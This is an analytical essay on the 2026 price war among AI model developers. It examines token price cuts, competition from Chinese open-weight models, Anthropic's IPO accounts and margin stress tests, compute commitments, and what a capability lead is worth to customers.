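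Woolf puts the saving on Fable 5.1 at 70–75%, which is right only if cache reads make up nearly the whole bill. In this example, they are nearly all of the tokens but only 71% of the Fable 5 bill, so the saving is 54%. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports a saving of about 40% over Opus 5 on typical work, compared with 49% in this example, presumably because a typical job reuses less text.

The example leaves out the surcharge for storing text, which would add about a dollar on either Opus model. It also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is often wrong. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30–40% more per task than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic charged the same rates for both.

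### How much cheaper serving explains

Both companies described their price cuts as savings passed on to customers. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. OpenAI attributed its cuts for GPT-6 Sol and Luna to improvements in caching and in how it runs the models (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

This is plausible for a new model. Engineers can design one that does fewer calculations per token, or one that keeps less data in memory for each token of history, which would make cache reads cheaper. Anthropic still charges $5 and $25 for the older Opus 5, which also fits the idea that the savings came from the new design, because better chips would have made every model cheaper to run. But Anthropic may see no point in discounting a model it wants customers to leave.

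Cheaper serving explains the 20% price cut to Terra much better than the 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level software that runs on the company's chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If those two gains were entirely separate, together they would lower costs by about 30%, which is enough to explain Terra's cut but far less than Luna's.

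Luna was the same model OpenAI had announced five weeks earlier at five times the price. OpenAI also cited years of efficiency work, but most of those years came before it set the June price. Serving costs almost certainly did not fall by 80% in five weeks. So either the June price was far above cost, or the July price was close to cost or below it.

### Rivalry and the Chinese models

降噪NoNoise cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts to win customers from Anthropic, partly because it expected Anthropic to do the same. Sonnet 5's cancelled price rise also looks like a response to competition, because the model hadn't changed and OpenAI had cut Terra's price to $2 for input and $12 for output eleven days earlier.

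The matching price lists are stronger evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic run different models on different mixtures of chips, so their costs are very unlikely to come to the same round numbers for small, medium and large models. They must be considering each other's prices when they set their own. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate spending company Ramp, told Nolan that the two are in a price war that makes it harder for them to profit from AI.

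Lower costs made the price cuts possible, and competition is a large part of why companies passed the savings on to customers. If Anthropic had no rivals and its costs fell by half, it would probably lower its prices somewhat to sell more, and keep the rest of the saving. Because OpenAI sells something similar, Anthropic has to give most of the saving to customers.

Cheaper Chinese open-weight models added to the pressure on prices. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026 at 14 cents for input, 28 cents for output and about a quarter of a cent for cache reads. The example job costs 34 cents on V4 Flash. The same job cost $7.20 on GPT-5.6 Luna in June and $1.44 after the July cut, and it costs 70 cents on GPT-6 Luna, which replaced it. Woolf points to a chart of quality against cost per task that OpenAI published with the July cut, on which GPT-5.6 Luna at its old price would have lost to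 DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model in the same family as V4 Flash.

OpenAI had reason to worry about DeepSeek. Vercel, which passes requests from other companies' software to AI models, publishes monthly figures on this traffic. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in May. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models as a whole had 29% of tokens by June, up from 11% in April. Customers still spent most of their money on closed models, and less than 4% on open-weight ones.

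Moonshot's Kimi K3 competes nearer the frontier. In July it cost about $3 for input and $15 for output, much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and less than a third as much as Fable 5. But in September OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, a third below K3's July price. If OpenAI had only wanted to stop customers leaving for K3, it probably could have charged as much as K3 or a little more. So although DeepSeek explains a good deal of the fall in prices for the cheapest models, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have priced their larger models mostly in response to each other.

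### Whether anyone is selling below cost

Some analysts think the cheapest prices are too low to last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) claims that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving, with private lenders covering the difference. That could be true of a small model like Luna, whose price cut was much larger than the efficiency gains OpenAI described. It is less likely for the big models, which are still priced much higher. Both companies also had a reason to limit their losses, since they were preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) put it, needed to show Wall Street "sustainable businesses".

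Company-wide margins can't settle the question. According to a report that 降噪NoNoise cites, OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025. That was before these cuts, and a company can have a positive margin overall while losing money on one of its models.

The most useful evidence would be the cost of serving a million tokens on each model before and after each price cut, but neither company publishes it. If cost and price fell by the same percentage, efficiency explains the cut. If cost fell by a smaller percentage but stayed below the price, competition reduced the margin. If cost ended up above the price, the company is selling at a loss.

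Outsiders can roughly estimate the cost of serving a model from the prices charged by companies that host open-weight models. A host doesn't pay for training and has little reason to sell at a loss for years, so its price suggests an upper limit on the cost of serving a model of that size. OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's size, so this comparison is hard to apply to Luna.

Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, so a customer can run Fable 5.2 for $4 and $20. This suggests that the full price is above cost, since it would be odd to halve a price that was already below cost. The evidence is weak, because idle chips cost the company nearly as much as busy ones, so it may accept almost any price for using them. Haiku 5.5's much higher price for long prompts suggests, if anything, that its basic price is close to cost. Long prompts take more memory and computing, but Anthropic might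 not have needed to charge extra for them if its margin were comfortable.

Later prices will also help show whether the low prices are sustainable. A company can sell below cost to gain customers, but eventually it has to raise the price, make the model cheaper to run or find someone to cover the loss. If OpenAI and Anthropic raise prices after a weaker rival leaves the market, that would suggest the low prices were never sustainable. So far, successor models have mostly been cheaper. OpenAI's promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol ended on 30 November, but by then GPT-6.2 Sol was available for half the promotional price.

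### The fall since 2020

Prices had been falling for years before the summer of 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that token prices for a fixed benchmark score may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At the slowest of those rates, prices halve in less than four months.

The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites another estimate that the expected cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about 3-fold a year on a harder one.

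For *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 list prices by hand, from GPT-3 in June 2020 to early 2026, and sorted them into three tiers by the price of a million input tokens. Flagship models cost more than $5, mid-tier models $0.50 to $5, and economy models less than $0.50. The title refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which Du takes to mean that the price of computing halves in that time.

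For each tier, Du fitted a curve in which the price falls by a constant percentage each year, P(t) = P₀e^(−λt), where P₀ is the starting price and λ is the rate of decline. The fitted halving time, (ln 2)/λ, is 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 years for the mid tier and 3.59 years for flagships. The curve hardly fits flagship prices. Its R² is 0.031, which means that time accounts for only about 3% of the variation in those prices.

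Even for the cheaper models, the fit is loose, with an R² of 0.19 for the economy tier and 0.31 for the mid tier. A bigger problem is that Du defines the tiers partly by price. A flagship that drops below $5 normally stops counting as a flagship, so the method hides some of the decline it is meant to measure. The sorting is also inconsistent, since Du's example of a mid-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, six times the tier's upper limit. Reclassifying a few old, expensive models could change the result a lot.

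Du also leaves out cache reads, so the method would have recorded no change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Du finds that prices for economy models fall by a little under half each year, while even the low end of Epoch AI's range is a 10-fold fall per year. Both can be right, because Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. Du's price curves don't account for the fact that a cheap model in 2026 can do far more than one in 2024.

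Du also found that the trend changed most in May 2024, when DeepSeek released a model at 14 cents and OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's price. Du concludes that technology drove prices down before then and competition did afterwards. This doesn't follow from the date, because DeepSeek's model was both a new competitor and a more efficient design, and either would be expected to make prices fall faster.

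Du has better evidence of pricing power from early 2025. OpenAI's o1, which worked through problems step by step before answering, cost $15 per million input tokens. DeepSeek then released R1, a model of the same kind, at 55 cents. DeepSeek could hardly have charged so little without a heavy loss if step-by-step reasoning were inherently expensive to serve. Much of OpenAI's price probably came from having almost no competition.

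### Why new models cost more than old capabilities

At first, only one or two developers sell a new level of capability, so customers who need it must pay their price or settle for a worse model. Other developers catch up within months, some with open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If a developer stopped improving its models, its customers could soon run equally capable ones at home.

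The developers also undercut their own prices. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September at a price of $32.50 for the example job. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which cost $18 for the same job and, according to Anthropic, performs at the same level on most work. At OpenAI, the cost of the job fell 87% in 26 days, from $70 on GPT-6 Astra at the start of September to $9 on GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of it, and Woolf found the two models comparable in use.

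Prices for the most capable models have fallen much more slowly. GPT-3 cost $60 for a million input tokens in 2020, GPT-4 cost $30 in 2023, Claude Opus 4 cost $15 in 2025, and Fable 5.2 costs $8. Prices have sometimes risen, too. OpenAI's o1-pro cost $150, and Fable 5 was twice the price of the Opus model before it. The most capable models are more expensive partly because they tend to be large and take more computing to run.

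For premise 3, this means a developer in the lead can still charge a high price, but perhaps only for a few weeks. If it relies on that price, it has to keep releasing better models and earn back each one's training cost before a cheaper model catches up.

### Why spending can rise while prices fall

Customers' total spending can rise even as prices fall. Woolf reports that in Vercel's October data, the average price customers paid per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level, but their total spending had risen. So they must have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Woolf argues that people are giving models more work because the models are getting better faster than they are getting cheaper.

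A company's AI bill can rise even when prices fall. If an agent that fixes bugs costs $36 per attempt, a company may use it only for bugs that would take an engineer half a day. At $9, the company might also use it for small bugs, or run three attempts at each bug and keep the best. Three attempts would cost $27, still less than one did before, but the monthly bill would rise if the company used the agent on enough additional bugs.

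The average price customers pay can also change when list prices don't. It rose by almost 20% in May, while spending rose by 43%. In July it fell by 13.6%, while spending grew by 37%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra on 30 July, too late to explain much of that month's fall. Vercel attributes the fall to customers changing their mix of models. For example, a company can lower its average price by moving simple tasks to DeepSeek.

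Compounding the monthly figures shows that spending through Vercel grew about two and a half times between April and July. Vercel's customers are mostly companies building AI into their own software, a fast-growing group, so other buyers may behave differently. Ramp's data on American businesses, which Fortune (2026) reported in September, are less encouraging for the developers. The price they paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. In August the top 1% of spenders, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%.

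## What company accounts show about margins

Anthropic's accounts show what the company as a whole keeps after paying its costs, which price lists don't show. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 with results up to June, then amended it on 2 November to add the third quarter and on 10 November to add an estimate of revenue at the end of October. The share sale later that month raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

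### Anthropic's results up to September 2026

The table shows Anthropic's results in billions of dollars. Computing costs include training and serving customers. Revenue and third-quarter computing costs come from Sacra. Computing costs for the earlier quarters are derived from Sacra's nine-month total and its ratio for the second quarter. Other costs are the remainder.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Other costs | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of computing |
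|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.73 | 3.39 | 3.01 | −1.67 | 1.40 |
| April–June | 11.56 | 5.56 | 5.03 | 0.97 | 2.08 |
| July–September | 16.96 | 9.86 | 7.66 | −0.57 | 1.72 |

Computing cost $8.9 billion, or 55% of revenue, in the first half of the year, according to these figures. Applying Huxiu's 48% to the half-year would give only $7.8 billion, because 48% is the share for the second quarter alone.

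The last column shows Anthropic's compute efficiency. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) puts it at about 0.40 in early 2025, when the company spent $2.50 on computing for every dollar it earned. That spending had fallen to 48 cents per dollar earned by the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third.

Anthropic's third-quarter margin looks worse as a percentage than in dollars. After paying for all its computing, the company had $6.0 billion left in the second quarter and $7.1 billion in the third. This money pays for staff, including safety researchers, and everything else the company does. It grew by more than $1 billion during a price war, which is good but limited evidence for premise 3.

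Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which excludes the cost of shares given to staff and non-cash donations to charity. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports that this profit rose from $2.24 billion to $2.46 billion between the two quarters, while the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. (Mowshowitz, writing before the amendment, cited a Bloomberg figure of 11%.) The adjusted figures make the company look slightly more profitable than it is, because paying staff in shares dilutes the existing owners' stakes even though it uses no cash.

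A fairer comparison leaves out only the donation-matching charge of nearly $2 billion, which turns the third-quarter loss into a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. That is about the same margin as in the second quarter. SemiAnalysis' *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over 1B*, a forecast made before the accounts were public, looks badly wrong against the official loss but about right when the donations are excluded.

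Anthropic's cash flow was stronger than its operating result. According to Sacra, its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz gives $3.9 billion for the first half, so the third quarter probably added about $2.7 billion despite the official loss. But operating cash flow normally excludes spending on buildings and equipment, and Anthropic plans to build its own data centres.

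### Why the net loss was so large

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, nearly five times its revenue. About $72 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and lets the lenders take 100 million shares instead of repayment. At $10 a share, the lenders' claim is worth $1 billion. If the share price rises to $80, the claim is worth $8 billion. A company that carries this debt at its current value must record the $7 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no money.

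Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, so the recorded loss was very large. The other shareholders do lose, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. But the recorded loss takes no money away from research, and Mowshowitz points out that the notes had in effect already become shares.

The net loss can even shrink when price competition squeezes margins. If investors had decided in June that this competition would ruin Anthropic, its notes would have lost value and the company would have recorded a gain.

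### What an 85% margin could mean

Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a margin far above any of these. It is probably some kind of gross margin, but it could cover the whole company or only one line of business. It can't be the operating margin, which was 8% in Anthropic's best quarter, or the share of revenue left after all computing costs, which was 52%.

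If the figure covers the whole company, serving customers would have cost about $1.7 billion in the second quarter, less than a third of the computing bill. Training, research and free users would account for the rest. That is possible, but the gross margin would have had to improve very fast. The investing site Longport reported early in 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024 and that the company expected it to pass 70% in 2027.

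Gross margin also depends on which costs are counted. Longport explains that Anthropic's usual gross margin counts the cost of running models for paying customers, and that adding the cost of free users would have lowered the later figure to about 38%. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treated the gross margin as one of the main things investors still needed to learn. Investors would learn little from an 85% margin without knowing which costs were counted.

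A gross margin excludes training costs, so even if the figure is right, it shows only that Anthropic could cut prices a long way before losing money on each request.

### How much of the squeeze came from prices

Anthropic estimated that price reductions on new models and contract discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is slightly more than its entire operating loss of $567 million, so the company would have broken even if customers had bought just as much at the old prices.

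Under the same assumption, another $600 million of revenue with no extra costs would have raised the adjusted margin from 14.5% to about 17.4%. The margin was 19.3% in the second quarter, so price cuts could account for about three of the five percentage points that Anthropic lost. This estimate is probably too high, because customers would have bought less at the old prices, and some of the cheaper models also cost less to run.

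Anthropic mainly blames the $5.0 billion of computing it rented at short notice. It hasn't published how much extra it paid, but if it paid 50% more than it would have under a long contract, the premium would have been about $1.7 billion, nearly three times the revenue it lost to price cuts.

Anthropic's computing costs grew 78% from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue would have grown 52% even without the price cuts. Each new model may well be cheaper to serve, as Anthropic said when it cut prices, but total computing costs also included training and the high cost of renting chips in a hurry.

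The third-quarter results barely reflect the deepest price cuts. Opus 5.5 went on sale on 22 September, nine days before the quarter ended, and Fable 5.2 came later. The fourth quarter will be the first full one at the new prices. The third-quarter accounts are also unaudited, as Rijo notes, so an audit could still change the figures.

The only later figure is the run rate, an estimate of the company's annual revenue if current sales continued. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of revenue from metered use by 13 and the last month of subscription revenue by 12. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculates that the run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October.

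October was the first full month after the Opus 5.5 price cut, so customers seem to have increased their use by more than enough to offset the lower price. But 28 days is a short period, and Anthropic warns that run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply. The run rate also excludes costs, so it can rise even if the margin disappears.

### A stress test

The second quarter is the only one of 2026 so far in which Anthropic made an operating profit, with revenue of $11.56 billion and costs of $10.58 billion. If customers had bought the same amount and costs had stayed the same, an average price cut of 8.4% would have removed the whole profit. For comparison, the list price of Opus 5.5 is 20% below that of Opus 5.

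Customers normally buy more when the price falls. If the average price falls by a fraction d, the amount sold must grow by 1/(1 − d) − 1 to keep revenue constant. For a 40% price cut, this is 1/0.6 − 1, or about 67%.

Serving 67% more tokens also takes more computing. If the whole computing bill rises in line with use, the cost per token has to fall by 40% to keep the bill unchanged. The table shows the second-quarter results in each case, in billions of dollars.

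| Case | Revenue | Computing | Other costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual second quarter | 11.56 | 5.56 | 5.03 | 0.97 |
| Price down 8.4%, same use | 10.58 | 5.56 | 5.03 | 0.00 |
| Price down 40%, same use | 6.93 | 5.56 | 5.03 | −3.65 |
| Price down 40%, use up 67% | 11.56 | 9.26 | 5.03 | −2.73 |
| Price down 40%, use up 67%, cost per token down 40% | 11.56 | 5.56 | 5.03 | 0.97 |

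The fourth case is too pessimistic, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. If half of the computing bill goes on serving customers, the loss would be $0.9 billion instead of $2.7 billion, and a 19% fall in the cost of serving a token would eliminate it. If serving takes only $1.7 billion, as the 85% figure might imply, the loss would be less than $0.2 billion even if serving costs did not fall. The danger of a price war therefore depends heavily on the true gross margin.

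A price cut can also raise profits. If serving takes half of the computing bill, serving costs fall by 40% along with prices, and use doubles, operating profit rises to $2.7 billion. Developers that cut prices presumably hope for a result like this.

Subscriptions give Anthropic some protection from price cuts because their monthly fees don't fall automatically with token prices. Subscriptions bring in about a fifth of revenue, so if only metered prices fell by 40%, the average price would fall by about 32%.

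Anthropic could break even on its operations every year and still pay for a great deal of safety work, because its operating costs already include the salaries and computing for that research. But it would have nothing in reserve, and any further price cut would force it to borrow, sell more shares or reduce some of its spending.

### Commitments that outlast the prices

Anthropic can't simply cut its computing bill when prices fall, because it has committed to buying computing for many years. Lorica added up the individual deals and got nearly $800 billion. The company's own total was $895.4 billion in the first amendment and $900.9 billion in the second, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $71 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and $452 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest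 is due between 2031 and 2045.

That schedule requires Anthropic to pay an average of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. In the third quarter, it spent on computing at an annual rate of about $39 billion. To pay $117 billion and keep computing at 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter, it would need revenue of about $244 billion a year, three times the October run rate. If the average price per token halved by then, customers would have to use six times as many tokens to produce that revenue.

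This calculation counts payments as costs in the year they are made, which accountants often don't do. It also assumes no new commitments, but the company has been adding them quickly. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that purchase commitments, which exclude the leases, were about $314 billion in the third quarter, up from $55 billion nine months earlier.

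Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less. Lorica adds that cancellation terms vary, but many of the deals are hard to get out of.

Losing customers costs a developer more when its payments for chips are fixed. PitchBook explains that a seller processes many customers' requests together, so that each read of the model's parameters from memory serves all of them. The cost per token therefore depends on how busy the chips are. Suppose a developer pays $100 million a month for chips that can process 50 trillion tokens. A million tokens cost $2 when the chips are fully used and $4 when they are half used. If a rival forces the price down to $3, a developer with fully used chips makes a dollar on every million tokens, while one with half-used chips loses a dollar.

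A developer with underused chips also has a strong reason to cut its own price. It has to pay for the chips anyway, so almost any sale that covers the electricity is better than none. If several developers have bought too much computing at once, they could push prices well below the level any of them needs to fund training.

Buying too little computing has been Anthropic's more immediate problem. Deutscher reports that the company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but third-quarter demand was higher than it expected and it had to rent chips at a premium. Long contracts would have saved money that quarter, and Nolan reports that Anthropic wants to replace its short-term computing with cheaper capacity of its own. A developer has to guess demand more than a year ahead, even though list prices can halve in a month.

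At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that it had yet to earn, about 1.5% of what it had promised to spend. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Lorica notes that many large customers can reduce their spending without waiting for a contract to end.

The company has a lot of time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added about $79 billion before fees. Even with no revenue from customers, the total would cover the next twelve months' commitments three times over, or half of all commitments due by the end of 2030.

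Investors were willing to provide that money after seeing the third-quarter loss. According to Ehsan, Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. In the end, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83. This is decent evidence that investors didn't expect the price war to destroy Anthropic's margins, although they may be wrong.

### Rivals that lose more money

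Outsiders know OpenAI's finances mostly from leaks. The AI news site TensorFeed reports, from figures circulating among bankers, that OpenAI had $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue. That would be a loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was 35 cents for every dollar of revenue, but the two figures may not be comparable, because OpenAI's may include financing costs that an operating loss leaves out.

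TensorFeed also reports that OpenAI expected to lose between $14 billion and $17 billion in all of 2026. If so, it lost almost half of that in the first three months, and either expected to lose much less later in the year or measured the two losses differently. OpenAI doesn't expect to bring in more cash than it spends before 2030. Its infrastructure commitments of more than $1.15 trillion are larger than Anthropic's.

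On these figures, OpenAI seems to have less room to cut prices than Anthropic, but it still cut them, and it often cut premium-model prices first or by more. Unprofitable rivals can force a developer to lower its prices as long as their investors keep funding them. OpenAI's investors may tolerate years of losses if they believe that the winner will eventually charge high prices. Anthropic then has to match prices that neither company can afford.

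Two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. The figures in their prospectuses come from 2025, before the price war between the American companies, but Chinese developers had been cutting prices since 2024.

Zhipu had revenue of about 190 million yuan ($27 million) in the first half of 2025 and a net loss of about 2.4 billion yuan. Its gross margin was 50% overall, but it was about 59% on installing models on customers' own computers and about zero on selling access through the cloud, where customers can switch easily. This is very close to what we would expect if the squeeze argument is right.

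MiniMax, by contrast, sold metered access to its models for far more than it cost to serve, even in a very competitive market. In the first nine months of 2025, it earned a gross margin of nearly 70% on access sold for use in other companies' software. Its consumer apps, which brought in most of its revenue, had a gross margin of about 5%, so its overall gross margin was 23% on revenue of about $53 million.

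Zhipu spent about eight times its revenue on research and development, and MiniMax more than three times. Both companies are small enough that a few years of growth could change this. But investors were covering their training costs, so they too were setting prices that didn't have to cover those costs.

### Google and the advantage of a rich parent

Google's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.6 billion, according to Caijing, about seven and a half times Anthropic's. If Google lost a billion dollars a quarter by selling Gemini too cheaply, the loss would equal less than 1% of its revenue. The same loss would have wiped out Anthropic's operating profit in its best quarter.

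Google's own chips may also give it lower costs than Anthropic, which rents computing from suppliers that want a profit. According to Sacra, another of Google's main advantages is that it can put Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software. Google can earn money from Gemini even when token prices are close to zero, for instance if the model keeps people using Search and seeing its advertisements. A developer that sells only AI has to recover the cost of the model from the people who use it.

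A long price war would therefore favour developers with wealthy parent companies or very patient investors, regardless of their views on safety. Anthropic would have to pay its safety researchers from a shrinking margin or from new money raised from shareholders.

Google has reasons to limit its price cuts. A cut applies to existing customers as well as new ones, so it costs Google more as Gemini's sales grow. Google also earns money from Anthropic, which has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, according to Rijo. If Google drove Anthropic out of business, it would lose one of its largest customers and the value of its stake in the company.

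Amazon has similar reasons to want Anthropic to survive. Ehsan reports that Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Ehsan also warns that some of the money Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic comes back to them as payments for computing, which makes it hard to tell how much computing Anthropic would buy without their investment. But in a price war, these financial ties give two of the richest companies in the world a reason to lend Anthropic money or ease its contract terms before letting it fail.

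## Whether a capability lead lets a developer charge more

During a price war in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left after paying for all its computing. According to Premise 3, this is because customers pay extra for Claude, which does the job better. They will pay a larger premium for some jobs than for others, and how long they keep paying it depends on how quickly rivals catch up.

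### What a better model is worth

If two companies sell identical products, each can win customers by undercutting the other, which pushes the price down to cost. According to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a seller can avoid this if its costs are lower than its rivals' or if customers don't regard the products as interchangeable.

Suppose a finished job is worth $50 to a customer, and a failed attempt costs the customer $10 in wasted staff time. The leading model succeeds 80% of the time, so an attempt is worth 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $10 = $38 on average. A rival's model succeeds 60% of the time, so an attempt is worth $26. If the rival charges its cost of $2, the customer gains $24 per attempt by using it. The leader can therefore charge up to $14 per attempt before the customer does better with the rival.

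The highest price the leader can charge is the rival's price plus (s₁ − s₂) × (V + C), where s₁ and s₂ are the leader's and the rival's success rates, V is the value of a finished job and C is the cost of a failure. In this example, each percentage point of lead is worth 60 cents. If the rival improves to 78%, the leader's maximum price falls to $3.20. The leader's model works as well as before, but if each job costs $3 to run, its profit per job drops from $11 to 20 cents.

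A small lead is worth much more when mistakes are expensive. If a failure might delete a company's customer records and cost $1,000, a two-point lead is worth $21 per job. On a routine job that both models always finish, such as sorting emails by topic, the lead is worth nothing and the leader has to charge the same $2 as its competitors.

The example assumes that the customer gets only one attempt, but programmers can often run automatic tests that show immediately whether code works. If spotting a failure costs nothing and every attempt has the same chance of success, the customer can run the rival's model until it succeeds. That takes 1/0.6 attempts on average, at a total cost of $3.33. The leader's model needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the leader can charge at most $2.67 per attempt. Its 20-point lead is then worth 67 cents an attempt, compared with $12 a job when failures were costly.

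In reality, a model that fails to fix a difficult bug will often fail the same way again, so the leader keeps more of its premium than this. But cheap checking is a particular problem for Anthropic, because programming is its strongest market and one of the easiest kinds of work to check automatically.

A higher success rate is a form of vertical differentiation, where all buyers agree which product is better. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) presents a theory based on this kind of difference, in which even a slightly better developer can take the whole market by limit pricing, which means setting a price just low enough that the rival can't win any buyers. In the example with the 78% rival, the leader would charge $3.19 and win every job. A developer can therefore dominate a market and still have very little left for research.

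Products are horizontally differentiated when buyers disagree about which is better. At the same price, one programmer may prefer how Claude writes code, while another prefers GPT. Fradkin thinks this matters a great deal for AI, because companies release better models several times a year and no company can expect to always have the best one. A developer whose models suit certain customers can charge them a markup even when its models are second best overall.

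### What customers paid for quality in 2025

Demirer and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of demand. They collected prices and usage from OpenRouter's public pages and matched them to scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines eight tests into an intelligence index. They also had Microsoft Azure records of how much each customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025.

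Across 152 models, they found that a score one point higher went with a price about 4% higher. Whether a model was open or closed made a much bigger difference. At the same score, open-weight models cost 87–90% less, so a closed model cost roughly eight to ten times as much as an open one that did equally well on the tests. Customers still mostly chose closed models. Open-weight models had about 25% of tokens in January 2025 and the same again in December, although they reached 45% in August. (The study's introduction gives their share as consistently below 30%, which the August figure contradicts.)

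Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue reached a similar result in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), also with OpenRouter data. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens, at roughly six times the price of open models. Many customers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on tests. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching those customers would have saved about $25 billion across the market in 2025.

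Either customers were wasting a lot of money or the tests don't measure something they care about. Demirer and colleagues allow for both. Benchmark scores may not measure how well a model handles a messy real-world task, for example, and some buyers may distrust open models because of privacy concerns, weaker support or an unfamiliar name. Unmeasured quality and distrust both give a closed developer pricing power for a while, but distrust is likely to fade as more companies try the cheap models and find that they work.

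Usage in 2026 suggests that a capability lead has been losing its power to support higher prices. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens that passed through Vercel in August. *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global) reports that Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one September week, compared with 21.8 trillion for American models. Many of the popular Chinese models are open-weight, though not all Chinese models are.

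These figures are shares of tokens, but a developer pays its researchers out of revenue. If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones, their 56% of the tokens would bring in only about 11% of the revenue. Expensive models can therefore keep most of the revenue even after cheap models take most of the work, at least until customers start moving their expensive work to cheap models too.

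Customers didn't need the best model for much of their work. By December 2025, the top model scored above 0.7 on the intelligence index, but 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (writing web pages that rank highly in search results), 17 cents for translation and only 16 cents for legal work. The low price for legal work is surprising, since legal mistakes can be expensive, but perhaps most of the work was bulk sorting of documents.

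No single model led in every kind of work, which is evidence of horizontal differentiation. Demirer and colleagues found Google's models ahead in just over half of the categories, while Anthropic's were the usual choice for programming until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August. They report the same pattern in a 2026 version of the study that uses only the OpenRouter data, written for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

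### Whether new models take customers from rivals

Fradkin's earlier study looked at what happened on OpenRouter when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. Programmers who liked Claude apparently moved to the new version, and people who used something else stayed with it. This suggests that customers don't see all good models as interchangeable, since a better one should then have taken business from all the others.

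Claude 3.7 Sonnet also kept its customers when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later. Gemini cost $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude, and scored 72.9% on a well-known programming test, compared with 60.4% for Claude without step-by-step reasoning. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or that some coding tools worked better with it.

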